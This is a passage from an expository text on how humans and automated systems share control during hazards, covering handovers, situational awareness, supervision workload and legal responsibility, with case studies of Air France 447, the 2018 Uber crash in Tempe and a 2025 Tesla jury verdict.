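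$$0.90 + 0.07 \times 0.99 = 0.969.$$

Out of 1,000 handovers, about 31 fail, and 30 of those involve drivers who did respond. The automatic stop protects drivers who don't respond, but it switches off when a driver takes the wheel, so it can't help if that driver then misjudges the situation. A design that treats every response as a success would miss nearly all of these failures.

### Air France flight 447

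In a 2009 aircraft accident, the pilots took over quickly but badly. According to the final report (2012) by BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, with two copilots in the cockpit and the captain resting, when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected at 02:10:05 UTC, followed by the automatic thrust control. An alarm sounded when the autopilot disconnected, but nothing had prepared the crew for it.

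One of the copilots took the controls within about a second, then pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled less than a minute after the disconnection. The faulty speed readings had also switched the flight controls to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall. The warning later stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computers to treat as valid, so lowering the nose, which was the correct action, could set it off again. The aircraft hit the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

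Keeping the aircraft level with its existing thrust would have been enough at first, so the crew had more time than it must have felt. BEA pointed to the crew's surprise and their lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The fault that made the autopilot disconnect also removed the information the pilots needed most. Similarly, when a car hands over control because its camera has failed in heavy rain, the driver has to look through the same rain.

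### Changing degree with workload

In the cases so far, the machine handed over control because it had reached a limit, but in adaptive automation the human's state can also trigger a change in control. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines adaptive automation as a real-time change in the degree of automation in response to conditions such as poor task performance or high workload. For example, control room software might take over routine valve adjustments when alarms accumulate and give them back once the operator has time.

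Adaptive automation is meant to avoid the usual problems of high automation, such as fading skills and operators losing track of what the machine is doing. O'Hara and Higgins reviewed the literature, consulted experts and visited a nuclear plant designer that is developing such systems. They found that adaptive automation generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. It also helped operators recognise and recover from automation failures, though the research on this is limited. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, participants monitored an automated task in a flight simulation, and some had to do the task by hand for ten minutes partway through. Those participants were better at detecting failures afterwards. A short return to Manual handling can therefore be useful even when the automation does not require it.

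The trigger for a handover is hard to choose. If the software responds only to errors, it helps after the operator has begun to fail. Heart rate or brain activity may change earlier, but they also change for many reasons besides workload. A single threshold can also make the system switch back and forth: the machine takes a task, the workload falls, the machine returns the task, and the workload rises again. Separate thresholds for taking and returning a task reduce this switching, as does a minimum time between changes.

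O'Hara and Higgins also found that adaptive systems work better when they follow etiquette like that of a human crew. A crew member who wants to take over a colleague's task would not normally interrupt a radio call to do so, or take over without saying so. Designers have relatively few detailed guidelines for building such behaviour into a machine.

### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when a person acts on a false belief about what the machine is doing or which degree it is at. It may have contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 into a mountain near Strasbourg in January 1992, which killed 87 of the 96 people on board. In one explanation that the investigators considered likely, the crew wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet per minute, but the autopilot was in a different mode, in which the same setting meant 3,300 feet per minute. The Patriot officer who ordered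 launchers to ready may have made a similar mistake about the automatic mode.

Adaptive automation adds to the risk because the machine can change the degree of shared control by itself, so the operator cannot rely on remembering the last button press. Confusion can also build up without any change of mode. *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), which covers driver assistance systems, warns that better systems may lead drivers to supervise less and even to mistake assistance for full automation.

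Regulation 157 requires the car to show a constant signal near the driver's line of sight to the road while the system is on, and to change this signal when it issues a transition demand. The car must also show when the system has switched off. It may not then switch automatically to a lesser system that keeps steering or controlling speed, because a driver who felt the car still steering might think the handover had not happened. The gradual steering support described above is an exception, but it must be weak enough not to give that impression.

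An adaptive system could follow the same principles by announcing each change, showing who has which task, and letting the operator refuse non-urgent changes. Having fewer degrees of shared control also helps, because a busy operator has less to keep track of with three clearly different modes than with a controller that adjusts its share continuously.

### Checking the design against a model of the human

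A designer can test such a controller on a computer before anyone drives with it. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, ask whether any strategy for switching between modes is safe, given what people may do. ("HCPS" stands for human-centred cyber-physical systems.) Their example is a car following another on a single-lane road. The controller has three modes:

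- In nominal mode, the driver chooses the acceleration and the controller leaves it alone.
- In advisory mode, the controller gives a hint and the driver looks again at the distance to the car ahead. In the seven degrees this is a Warning.
- In intervention mode, the controller replaces the driver's choice with braking, which is Override.

The controller predicts one or two steps ahead and switches modes based on the time headway (the gap divided by the following car's speed) and the time to collision (the gap divided by the difference between the two cars' speeds). Example limits are 1.5 seconds for time headway and 2 seconds for time to collision. The controller leaves intervention mode only when both have returned to values considered safe.

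The method needs a description of the driver that a computer can search exhaustively. Hajnorouzi and colleagues start with a simulated driver built in ACT-R, a psychological model of how people perceive, decide and act in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. The simulated driver is too complicated to search directly, so a learning algorithm feeds it sequences of headways, records its responses, and builds a simpler state machine that responds the same way. When a test sequence reveals a difference between the two, the algorithm corrects the state machine. With four levels of headway, the result had 13 states and 52 transitions.

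The search is then a game between the controller, which chooses among its permitted actions, and an opponent, which chooses everything else, including the driver's responses and sensor errors. A winning strategy gets the following car to its destination without hitting the car ahead, whatever the opponent does. If no such strategy exists, the designer can give the controller more powers, such as braking, or learn a more detailed model of the driver.

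A winning strategy existed in the example. At one point in the simulation, the measured headway was down to zero and the driver still wanted to accelerate, but the controller braked. At two other points in the published extract, the car is in nominal mode and its acceleration differs from the driver's choice, though the strategy requires them to match. The log may record the two values at different steps, but a designer would want to confirm this before trusting the strategy.

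The guarantee covers only behaviour that the learned model contains. Hajnorouzi and colleagues plan to run each strategy against the full simulated driver and feed any failures back into the learning, but they have not yet done this or tested the method on people. Methods of this kind usually assume that the controller has all the relevant information about the driver's state of mind, whereas a real car has only indirect signs such as gaze. The controller could not distinguish an attentive driver from one whose eyes are on the road but whose thoughts are elsewhere.

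## What the supervisor must know at each degree

A driver can watch the road with both hands on the wheel and still not realise that the lorry in the next lane is about to pull out. This driver lacks situational awareness, which means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. The engineer Mica Endsley, who defined it this way, treats the three parts as levels that build on each other.

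Suppose a pump is giving a hospital patient an opioid painkiller. A nurse who notices that the patient is taking only eight breaths a minute has perceived the important fact. Understanding it means recognising that the drug is slowing the breathing. Foresight means knowing that the breathing may slow further if the pump keeps running, and that the pain will return some time after the pump stops.

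People can fail at any of these levels. The crew of Air France 447 heard the stall warning but never understood that the aircraft had stalled. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado misunderstood what a symbol on a screen stood for. In *Situation awareness measurement*, Salmon suggests that poor awareness of friendly and enemy forces may contribute to losses like that one, and notes that military command centres still had no valid and reliable way to measure this awareness.

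### How researchers measure it

The best-known method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers run the task in a simulator, freeze it at a moment the participant cannot predict, blank the displays and ask questions. An air traffic controller might have to say how high a certain aircraft is (perception), which two aircraft are in conflict (understanding) and which will soon need a new instruction (foresight). The researchers compare the answers with the simulator's record and restart the task.

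The method has several limits. Nobody can freeze a real aircraft or motorway. Participants who expect questions may pay attention to things they would otherwise ignore. Because the displays are blank, the test partly measures memory, so an operator who knows where to look up a pressure but not its current value gets no credit. A few freezes also produce too few answers for a precise score. If someone gets 16 out of 20 independent questions right, their true share of correct answers could plausibly be from 58% to 92%.

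Other researchers question operators while the task continues and the displays stay on, and time their answers. This method gives operators credit for knowing where to look, but answering becomes an extra task. Asking operators to rate their own awareness is easier, but they cannot report a hazard they have missed.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) combines 14 earlier reviews, which together cover more than 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. Most of the tools have little supporting evidence. SAGAT has the most, and the review tentatively recommends it despite concerns about how practical it is.

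A supervisor who scores well on situation awareness may still respond poorly. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance. A supervisor may know what is wrong but lack the skill or authority to deal with it, like the controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the Überlingen conflict developing in Zurich's airspace.

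### The minimum at each degree

The functions that each degree leaves to the supervisor determine the minimum they must know. A supervisor who has to choose a mitigation needs to know the hazard and the options, while one who only has to stop a mistaken mitigation needs to know what the machine is doing. The knowledge required therefore shifts from the hazard towards the machine as the degrees progress from Manual handling to Override.

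A dagger (†) in the table marks an entry that also appears in published requirements or research. The other entries are deductions from the division of functions.

| Degree | Must perceive | Must understand | Must foresee | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual handling | the signs of the hazard | what they mean and how urgent they are | how the hazard will develop and what each response would do | early enough to complete a mitigation within the time budget |
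| 2. Warning | the alarm, and whether the alarm system works† | which hazard set it off and how serious it is | the same as for Manual handling | the same, but the machine has already used part of the budget |
| 3. Advice | the alarm and the recommendation | the reasons for the recommendation†, and whether data are missing† | what will happen if the human follows it or rejects it | the same as for Warning |
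| 4. Consent | the proposal and the evidence for it | its reasons† and the alternatives† | what approval will set in motion, and what silence will lead to | while the machine can still complete the mitigation |
| 5. Veto | the proposal and the time left to object | its reasons† and the alternatives† | what the machine will do if nobody objects | before the countdown ends |
| 6. Override | the machine's mode† and what it is doing† | its intention† and its limits† | what it will do next†, and what harm a mistake could cause | while a mistaken mitigation is still reversible |
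| 7. Full autonomy | nothing during the event; at other times, whether the operating conditions still hold | which conditions the design relies on | when those conditions will end | before the machine leaves them |

Several of the marked entries come from standards. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor et al., 2026) collects 361 requirements from 14 sources, including NASA, the FAA and the international standards body ISO. The NASA standard has categories for reporting an automated system's status and announcing a change of mode. The paper also describes a decision aid that explains its reasoning and alerts the user when it lacks the data for a recommendation.

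The table's entry on alternatives is based on *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), a review of twelve articles. The paper passes on a set of questions that users should be able to ask, such as why the system did A instead of B, when it fails, and how to correct its errors. It also points out that an overseer needs both enough knowledge to understand the system and the power to intervene, but the table covers only the knowledge.

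At the Override degree, the supervisor must decide how far to trust the machine at a given moment. Endsley (2018) lists in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* what people must know to do this: whether the machine is working, whether its data are good, whether it is within the limits of its programming, and whether its actions will serve their goals. They must also predict what it will do next. The 737 MAX crews could not have known all this about MCAS, because Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual.

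A past accident also illustrates the entry about checking the alarm system. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a Northwest Airlines MD-80 that took off from Detroit in 1987 with its flaps and slats in the wrong position. The crew relied on a take-off warning that did not sound, and all but one of the people on board died.

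What the nurse must know about the painkiller pump changes with each degree. Suppose the pump has a sensor that measures the patient's blood oxygen. At Warning, the nurse hears an alarm and has to find out whether the patient is in danger or the sensor has slipped off a finger. At Consent, the pump proposes a pause, and the nurse also needs to know why it proposes this rather than a lower dose. The nurse must also know that the drug will keep flowing until someone answers. At Override, the pump has already paused, and the nurse must notice this and know whether it will restart by itself.

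At Full autonomy, nobody needs to know anything while the pump responds. But if someone gives a patient extra oxygen, the sensor reading can stay normal for some time while the patient's breathing slows. Whoever turns on the oxygen needs to know that the pump is then operating outside the conditions its designers assumed.

A designer can turn each cell of the table into a question, run the hazard in a simulator, pause the simulation just before the deadline and check whether supervisors can answer. If most of them cannot, the system does not in practice operate at its stated degree of shared control.

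### Knowing the situation and being able to take over

Researchers describe people who no longer control a process directly as "out of the loop". *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment that tested how this affected thirty university students at ten levels of automation. Coloured boxes of different sizes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds, and the students had to eliminate them before they arrived. There were always too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy.

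The students did four ten-minute trials. In two trials, the automation stopped three times, and the students had to do the whole task by hand for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked SAGAT questions.

In normal operation, automation helped most when the computer carried out actions that the student had chosen. When the automation stopped, students who had been lining up targets for the computer to process recovered more slowly and dealt with fewer boxes. Kaber and Endsley think these students were focusing on future targets rather than on what was currently on the screen.

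In awareness, the levels differed only in how well the students understood the task. Understanding was better where the computer chose the strategy or helped to choose it, which Kaber and Endsley attribute to the lighter load. At one of these levels, Automated Decision Making, the students understood the situation comparatively well but were among the worst at taking over, so a designer who measured only awareness would have thought it a good arrangement.

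The game was simple, and the software switched the students to manual control, so they did not have to notice a failure themselves. A supervisor who must first notice that the machine has failed has a harder task.

### The lumberjack effect

Single experiments of this size often contradict each other. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, defends a general pattern they identified in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. More automation improves performance while the automation works, but worsens it when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

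The 18 experiments used very different tasks and measures, so the meta-analysis compared rankings. For each experiment, it ranked the systems by how automated they were and by how well people did with them, and calculated Kendall's tau. Without ties, this is

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of systems that come in the same order in both rankings and $D$ the number that come in opposite orders. With three systems there are three pairs. If two agree and one does not, tau is 1/3. A tau of 1 means that the rankings match completely, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

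| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures are based on rankings that record whether one system was significantly better than another, but not by how much. The results for awareness are also mixed, since five of the eleven experiments pointed to a loss, four showed no effect and two showed a gain.

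Six experiments compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects or carries out an action. The average tau was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, but the second average comes from only two of the experiments, both by the same research group.

In the seven degrees, the machine moves from analysing information to selecting an action between Warning and Advice. It gains formal authority to act without approval only two steps later, between Consent and Veto. If the pattern is real, people may therefore start to lose the ability to manage alone while they still make every decision. A plausible reason is that people remember a choice better if they worked it out themselves than if they merely accepted it. The finding also casts doubt on the common advice to choose a medium level of automation, since the meta-analysis found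 no sign of a level that brings the benefits without the drawbacks.

### Where drivers look

There is more data on cars, though it is mostly about attention. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants to compare manual driving with SAE Level 2, which for most hazards is at the Override degree.

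Drivers' mental workload was practically the same when they supervised the car as when they drove it. The difference was 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.15. This gives little support to the hope that automation frees the mind to look for hazards.

With the automation on, drivers looked less at the road and more at the dashboard and elsewhere, by about half a standard deviation. In the motorway example, the driver has 2.5 seconds. A two-second glance at a screen, starting just as the obstacle appears, would leave half a second. The test driver in the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, had also been looking away from the road.

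It is less certain whether drivers also do more side tasks, such as texting. In simulators they clearly did, by 0.76 standard deviations, but this figure comes from only three groups of participants. In seven groups on real roads, the difference was 0.11 and not statistically significant. Publication bias may also have inflated the side-task result, but Vasta and Biondi found no sign of such bias in the glance results.

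A driver who looks around more may also be gathering useful information. In a simulator experiment by He and colleagues (2022), drivers using partial automation spent more time looking at clues to what the traffic would do next. The automation may have helped these drivers anticipate traffic.

### The objection from complex plants

The students in most of these experiments learned their task in a few hours, while people who run power stations train for years. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used anyone other than students. With more automation, airline pilots did better in one experiment, and military personnel with no experience of the task did worse in another. The other two, one with air traffic controllers and one with active-duty military personnel,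 showed no effect. None of the four showed a loss of awareness. Only the experiment with controllers measured the response to failure, and it did not find a worse response.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning tested licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room. A computer helped the crews carry out test procedures at four degrees of automation, from none to high. Awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the lumberjack prediction. Workload and the handling of failures did not change.

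Wickens and colleagues made five criticisms:

- The computer that helped the crews never failed. What failed was a valve in the plant.
- The awareness test asked which plant readings were important, not what their values were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The crews' own ratings of how far they felt out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight.
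- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference in how they handled failures.
- There was no measure of routine performance, so nobody could compare it with performance after a failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

The criticism about the valve is the most important for hazard mitigation, and it suggests that both sides may be right. A supervisor can face a hazard in the plant while the automation works, or a failure of the automation itself. Good automation can help with a stuck valve by doing part of the assessment, which leaves the crew more time to think. The lumberjack effect concerns the moment when this help disappears or becomes wrong. The nuclear experiment did not test that moment, and the student experiments did not test experts, so how trained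 crews cope when highly automated support fails is still an open question. A plant operator should test this with its own crews rather than assume either side is right.

Jamieson and Skraaning also give evidence from airline practice against relying on levels. Several airlines wrote fixed levels of automation into their rules for pilots and later dropped the levels. The autopilot, automatic thrust and flight computer can each be on or off, and the combinations do not form a single order. A pilot has to know which functions are on and cannot tell this from a level number.

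### The irony of rare interventions

Supervisors of reliable machines get little practice at taking over. According to figures that Endsley quotes, Waymo's test cars in California drove 5,596 miles per disengagement in 2017, and Mercedes-Benz's drove 4.5 miles. A disengagement is an event in which the automation switches off or the test driver takes over. At an average of 30 miles an hour, a Mercedes driver would see one every nine minutes and a Waymo driver one every 187 hours. Companies did not all count disengagements in the same way, but the difference is large enough to hold despite that. The Mercedes driver had good reason to watch closely, while the Waymo driver, in a much better car, might go weeks without taking over.

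In 1983 Bainbridge described the irony that the most successful automated plants, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators used to get their practice from the easy parts of the job, which the machine now does.

Lack of practice also makes it harder to understand the state of the process. A practised operator adjusts a process with a few well-timed actions, but one who is out of practice may overcorrect and make it oscillate. The operator then cannot tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or the result of the last mistake. Correcting the oscillation adds to the workload when it is already high.

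The supervisor also needs time to learn the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over from a machine in a hurry must decide without this preparation. Driving studies report takeover times of a few seconds, but these measure a much simpler achievement.

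People can write down readings without noticing what they are, so making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or else having them practise on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach how the process behaves, but fast and accurate reactions need a realistic one. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, training also has to cover general strategies for working out what is wrong. Written procedures cannot replace this training. Bainbridge finds it ironic that plants train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions do not cover.

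Training cannot help with failures that come without warning and become dangerous within seconds. Bainbridge argues that nobody should build the plant if a reliable automatic response to such failures is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

Better displays may help. According to slides from NASA's online engineering academy, transparency, meaning a display of what the automation is doing and why, can reduce the harm of failures without giving up the benefits of automation. It would make several entries in the Override row easier to meet. But the 2014 meta-analysis found no link between the type of display and how well people coped with failures, although it included too few experiments to rule one out. A display also helps only if the supervisor is looking at it, and people have less reason to look when the automation is reliable.

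### How many machines one person can supervise

A supervisor of several machines has to build up this knowledge for each one in turn. Robotics researchers use a simple formula for the largest number of machines that one person can handle. The neglect time $N$ is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. The interaction time $I$ is how long the person needs to bring it back up. The number is

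$$\frac{N+I}{I}.$$

If a delivery robot can run for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can supervise $(9+1)/1 = 10$ robots. The supervisor helps each robot for a minute and returns to the first just as its nine minutes run out.

The interaction time must include the time the supervisor spends finding out what is going on. If the supervisor needs half a minute to understand each robot's surroundings and then a minute to help, $I$ is 1.5 minutes and the number falls to $(9+1.5)/1.5 = 7$.

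The formula also assumes that the robots take turns needing help. Suppose instead that each of the ten robots needs help a tenth of the time, at random and independently of the others. Two or more then need help at the same moment about 26% of the time. With five robots, this falls to about 8%. Routine requests can wait in a short queue, but when a request concerns a hazard, the wait uses up part of the time budget.

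Hazards with a common cause are worse because they can occur at the same time. If fog stops all ten robots at once and each needs a minute of help within three minutes, the supervisor can save only three. When hazards coincide, the number of robots the supervisor can save is the time budget divided by the interaction time, and it doesn't depend on the neglect time, which is how long a robot normally runs unattended.

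Waymo reports about 70 remote assistants and 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per assistant. If each request takes one minute, the formula requires each car to operate on its own for at least 42 minutes between requests. This may be easy on an ordinary day. But if a power cut causes 300 cars to request help at once, each assistant gets four or five requests, and some cars wait about four minutes before anyone looks at their problem.

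The degree of shared control also changes how many machines one person can supervise. At Consent, a machine can call the supervisor when it has a proposal. At Override, the supervisor has to notice a mistaken mitigation, possibly within seconds and without any call, and so has to watch the whole time. The neglect time is then close to zero and the formula gives one machine per supervisor, so if a company puts one person in charge of ten, nine are in practice unsupervised.

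## Who is responsible at each degree

If one of those nine robots hits a pedestrian while the supervisor is helping the tenth, the company may hold the supervisor responsible. Whether that is fair depends on what the supervisor could have done, and on whether the issue is blame, punishment or compensation.

### Four senses of responsibility

People use the word "responsibility" for a task, moral blame, criminal liability and the duty to compensate, which need not all fall on the same person. Suppose the painkiller pump's alarm sounds and nobody comes. The nurse on duty had the task of answering it. If the nurse heard it and stayed in the break room, the patient's family will blame the nurse, and if the patient dies, a prosecutor may bring charges. The hospital or its insurer will probably pay the damages.

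A nurse who misses an alarm while resuscitating another patient has failed at the task but deserves no blame. The hospital may have to pay for a nurse's mistake even if its managers did everything right. Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for harm even if nobody proves carelessness. Courts require stronger proof for a conviction than for an award of damages, so the same event can lead to both an acquittal and a large award.

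Even at Full autonomy, a machine takes over only the task. Nobody can usefully blame it, imprison it or make it pay for damage, so those three kinds of responsibility fall on people and companies, or on nobody.

### Authority, ability and responsibility

Flemisch and colleagues proposed a rule in 2012 for dividing responsibility between people and machines:

$$\text{responsibility} \le \text{authority} \le \text{ability}.$$

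Ability includes skill and resources such as time and tools, and authority includes the right to change who is in control. Designers and employers assign responsibility beforehand, and others judge it afterwards. When a parent and a small child cross a busy road, the parent decides when to cross and is responsible for the result because the child has little ability to judge the traffic.

None of the three quantities has a unit, so the rule works best as two questions about each function: was this person allowed to perform it, and could they have done so within the time budget? The controllers in Karlsruhe could see the Überlingen conflict but had no authority over the aircraft, so they can't be blamed for not redirecting them. The 737 MAX crews had the authority to cut off the stabiliser motor, but several simultaneous warnings made it hard for them to see that they needed to.

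The worst violation Flemisch and colleagues describe is a machine that does the whole task while the human keeps all the responsibility. They also knowingly broke the rule in a prototype car by giving the driver more authority than ability. The car took over in emergencies that developed too fast for the driver, but the driver could still override it because the law at the time required this.

The rule limits what a supervisor can be held responsible for, but it doesn't determine who is responsible for the rest. Usually someone else made the choice that left the supervisor helpless, such as the designer who set a three-second countdown or the manager who assigned ten robots to one person. They made it months earlier, with time to think. The rule also doesn't limit compensation, since an insurer can reasonably pay for an accident it had no power to prevent.

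The table applies the rule to the seven degrees, covering both the task and the blame for neglecting it. It is deduced from the rule and does not describe any country's law. The operator company is the organisation that runs the machine, such as a hospital, an airline or a taxi firm. A private car has no such company, so its owner handles maintenance and the manufacturer takes on most of the company's other duties.

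| Degree | Supervisor | Operator company | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual handling | noticing the hazard and responding, if it was visible in time | training, rest and staffing | controls and displays that work |
| 2. Warning | responding to the alarm | keeping the alarm working and someone within earshot | missed hazards, false alarms and unclear or late warnings |
| 3. Advice | following or rejecting the advice on the evidence available | a rule for conflicting advice, and practice in using it | bad recommendations and undisclosed gaps in the data |
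| 4. Consent | approving or refusing in time | a workload that leaves time to judge | what the screen hides, and any action beyond what the human approved |
| 5. Veto | objecting, if the grounds were visible and the wait was long enough | keeping someone on watch | the length of the wait, and mistakes nobody could have caught |
| 6. Override | interrupting a mistaken mitigation that was recognisable and still reversible | training, and checks that supervisors are watching | the mitigation itself, including harm done before anyone could interrupt |
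| 7. Full autonomy | nothing during the event | maintenance, and use within the permitted conditions | the whole response, up to a safe state |

A supervisor can be blamed for an approval only if it met the conditions for a real one. A supervisor who had two seconds to decide and a misleading screen has formally consented, but most of the responsibility belongs in the other two columns.

Gleirscher and Kugele expect vendors to own more of the risk as autonomy grows, which fits the last column. The rule is least helpful where two parties have the same task at the same moment, as in the entries marked "both" in Gleirscher's responsibility matrix for handovers, because it doesn't determine how to divide blame between two people who both had the authority and ability to act. Juries sometimes have to divide blame in such cases, and they assign each party a percentage.

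### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for 19 minutes with one operator in the driver's seat. These details come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

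The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary, then along the next lane | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown object | switches between stationary and along the next lane | none |
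| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary, then along the next lane | none |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

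Uber's engineers designed the car to hold back its braking because they worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If avoiding a collision needed braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up too abruptly, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It gave the operator no signal that this second had begun. If the car could then still avoid the collision within those limits, it braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

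At 44 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 28 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 1.4 seconds at that speed. The time budget was therefore about four seconds, and the software recognised the emergency just after that time ran out. If the car had braked at a constant 7 m/s² from that moment, it would still have hit her, but at roughly 17 mph instead of 39 and about 0.4 seconds later. The reduced impact speed would have been somewhat higher in practice, because real brakes take time to build up force.

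The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said that the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

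While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down six seconds before impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and gave her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to counter their complacency as contributing factors. Streetsblog USA adds that Uber had gone from two test drivers per car to one five months before the crash.

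For ordinary hazards the operator was at Override, because the car braked by itself and she could take over. For a hazard that needed harder braking, the car at first did nothing and gave her no warning, which put her at Manual handling. She therefore had to handle the hazards that gave her the least time by herself, after many miles in which she had not needed to intervene.

Prosecutors charged only the operator. In 2019 a county attorney found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, and in 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

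The rule of authority and ability made it fair to hold her responsible for looking away, since she was free to watch the road and brake. But the rule also made Uber responsible for the one-second delay, the missing alert, the disabled Volvo brakes and the loss of a second operator. She had no say in these four decisions, and Uber had both the authority and the ability to change them. Uber later changed much of the design. In the new version, the software kept an object's history when its classification changed, it could brake hard to reduce an impact, and Volvo's system stayed on.

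### The Florida verdict

A crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 led to a different division of responsibility. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, who were standing nearby. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was badly hurt.

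*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts both sides accepted before trial. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet, but gave no audible warning and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash, with only a visual alert. McGee had been pressing the accelerator to exceed Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road. The car had displayed a message 66 seconds before the crash that the cruise control would not brake while he did this. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the emergency braking, and the plaintiffs' own expert never firmly stated that the emergency braking should have activated.

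McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He knew that the car would not stop for signs, so the stop sign was at Manual handling. But he believed that the car would brake for a parked car, so he thought that hazard was at a higher degree than it was.

Both sides accepted that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash. Tesla's opportunities to prevent it had come earlier. In three months, the system had recorded 23 "strikeouts" against McGee for inattentive driving. He often cleared them by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. The owner's manual restricted the steering function to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on a two-lane county road. The Southern District of Florida also records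 that Tesla had recorded the misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that blaming the driver may no longer work for the company in front of juries. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the jury put the harm at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share was

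$$0.33 \times (59 + 70) \approx 42.6\ \text{million dollars}.$$

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and are not based on the victims' loss. Most of what Tesla owes therefore does not depend on the 33%.

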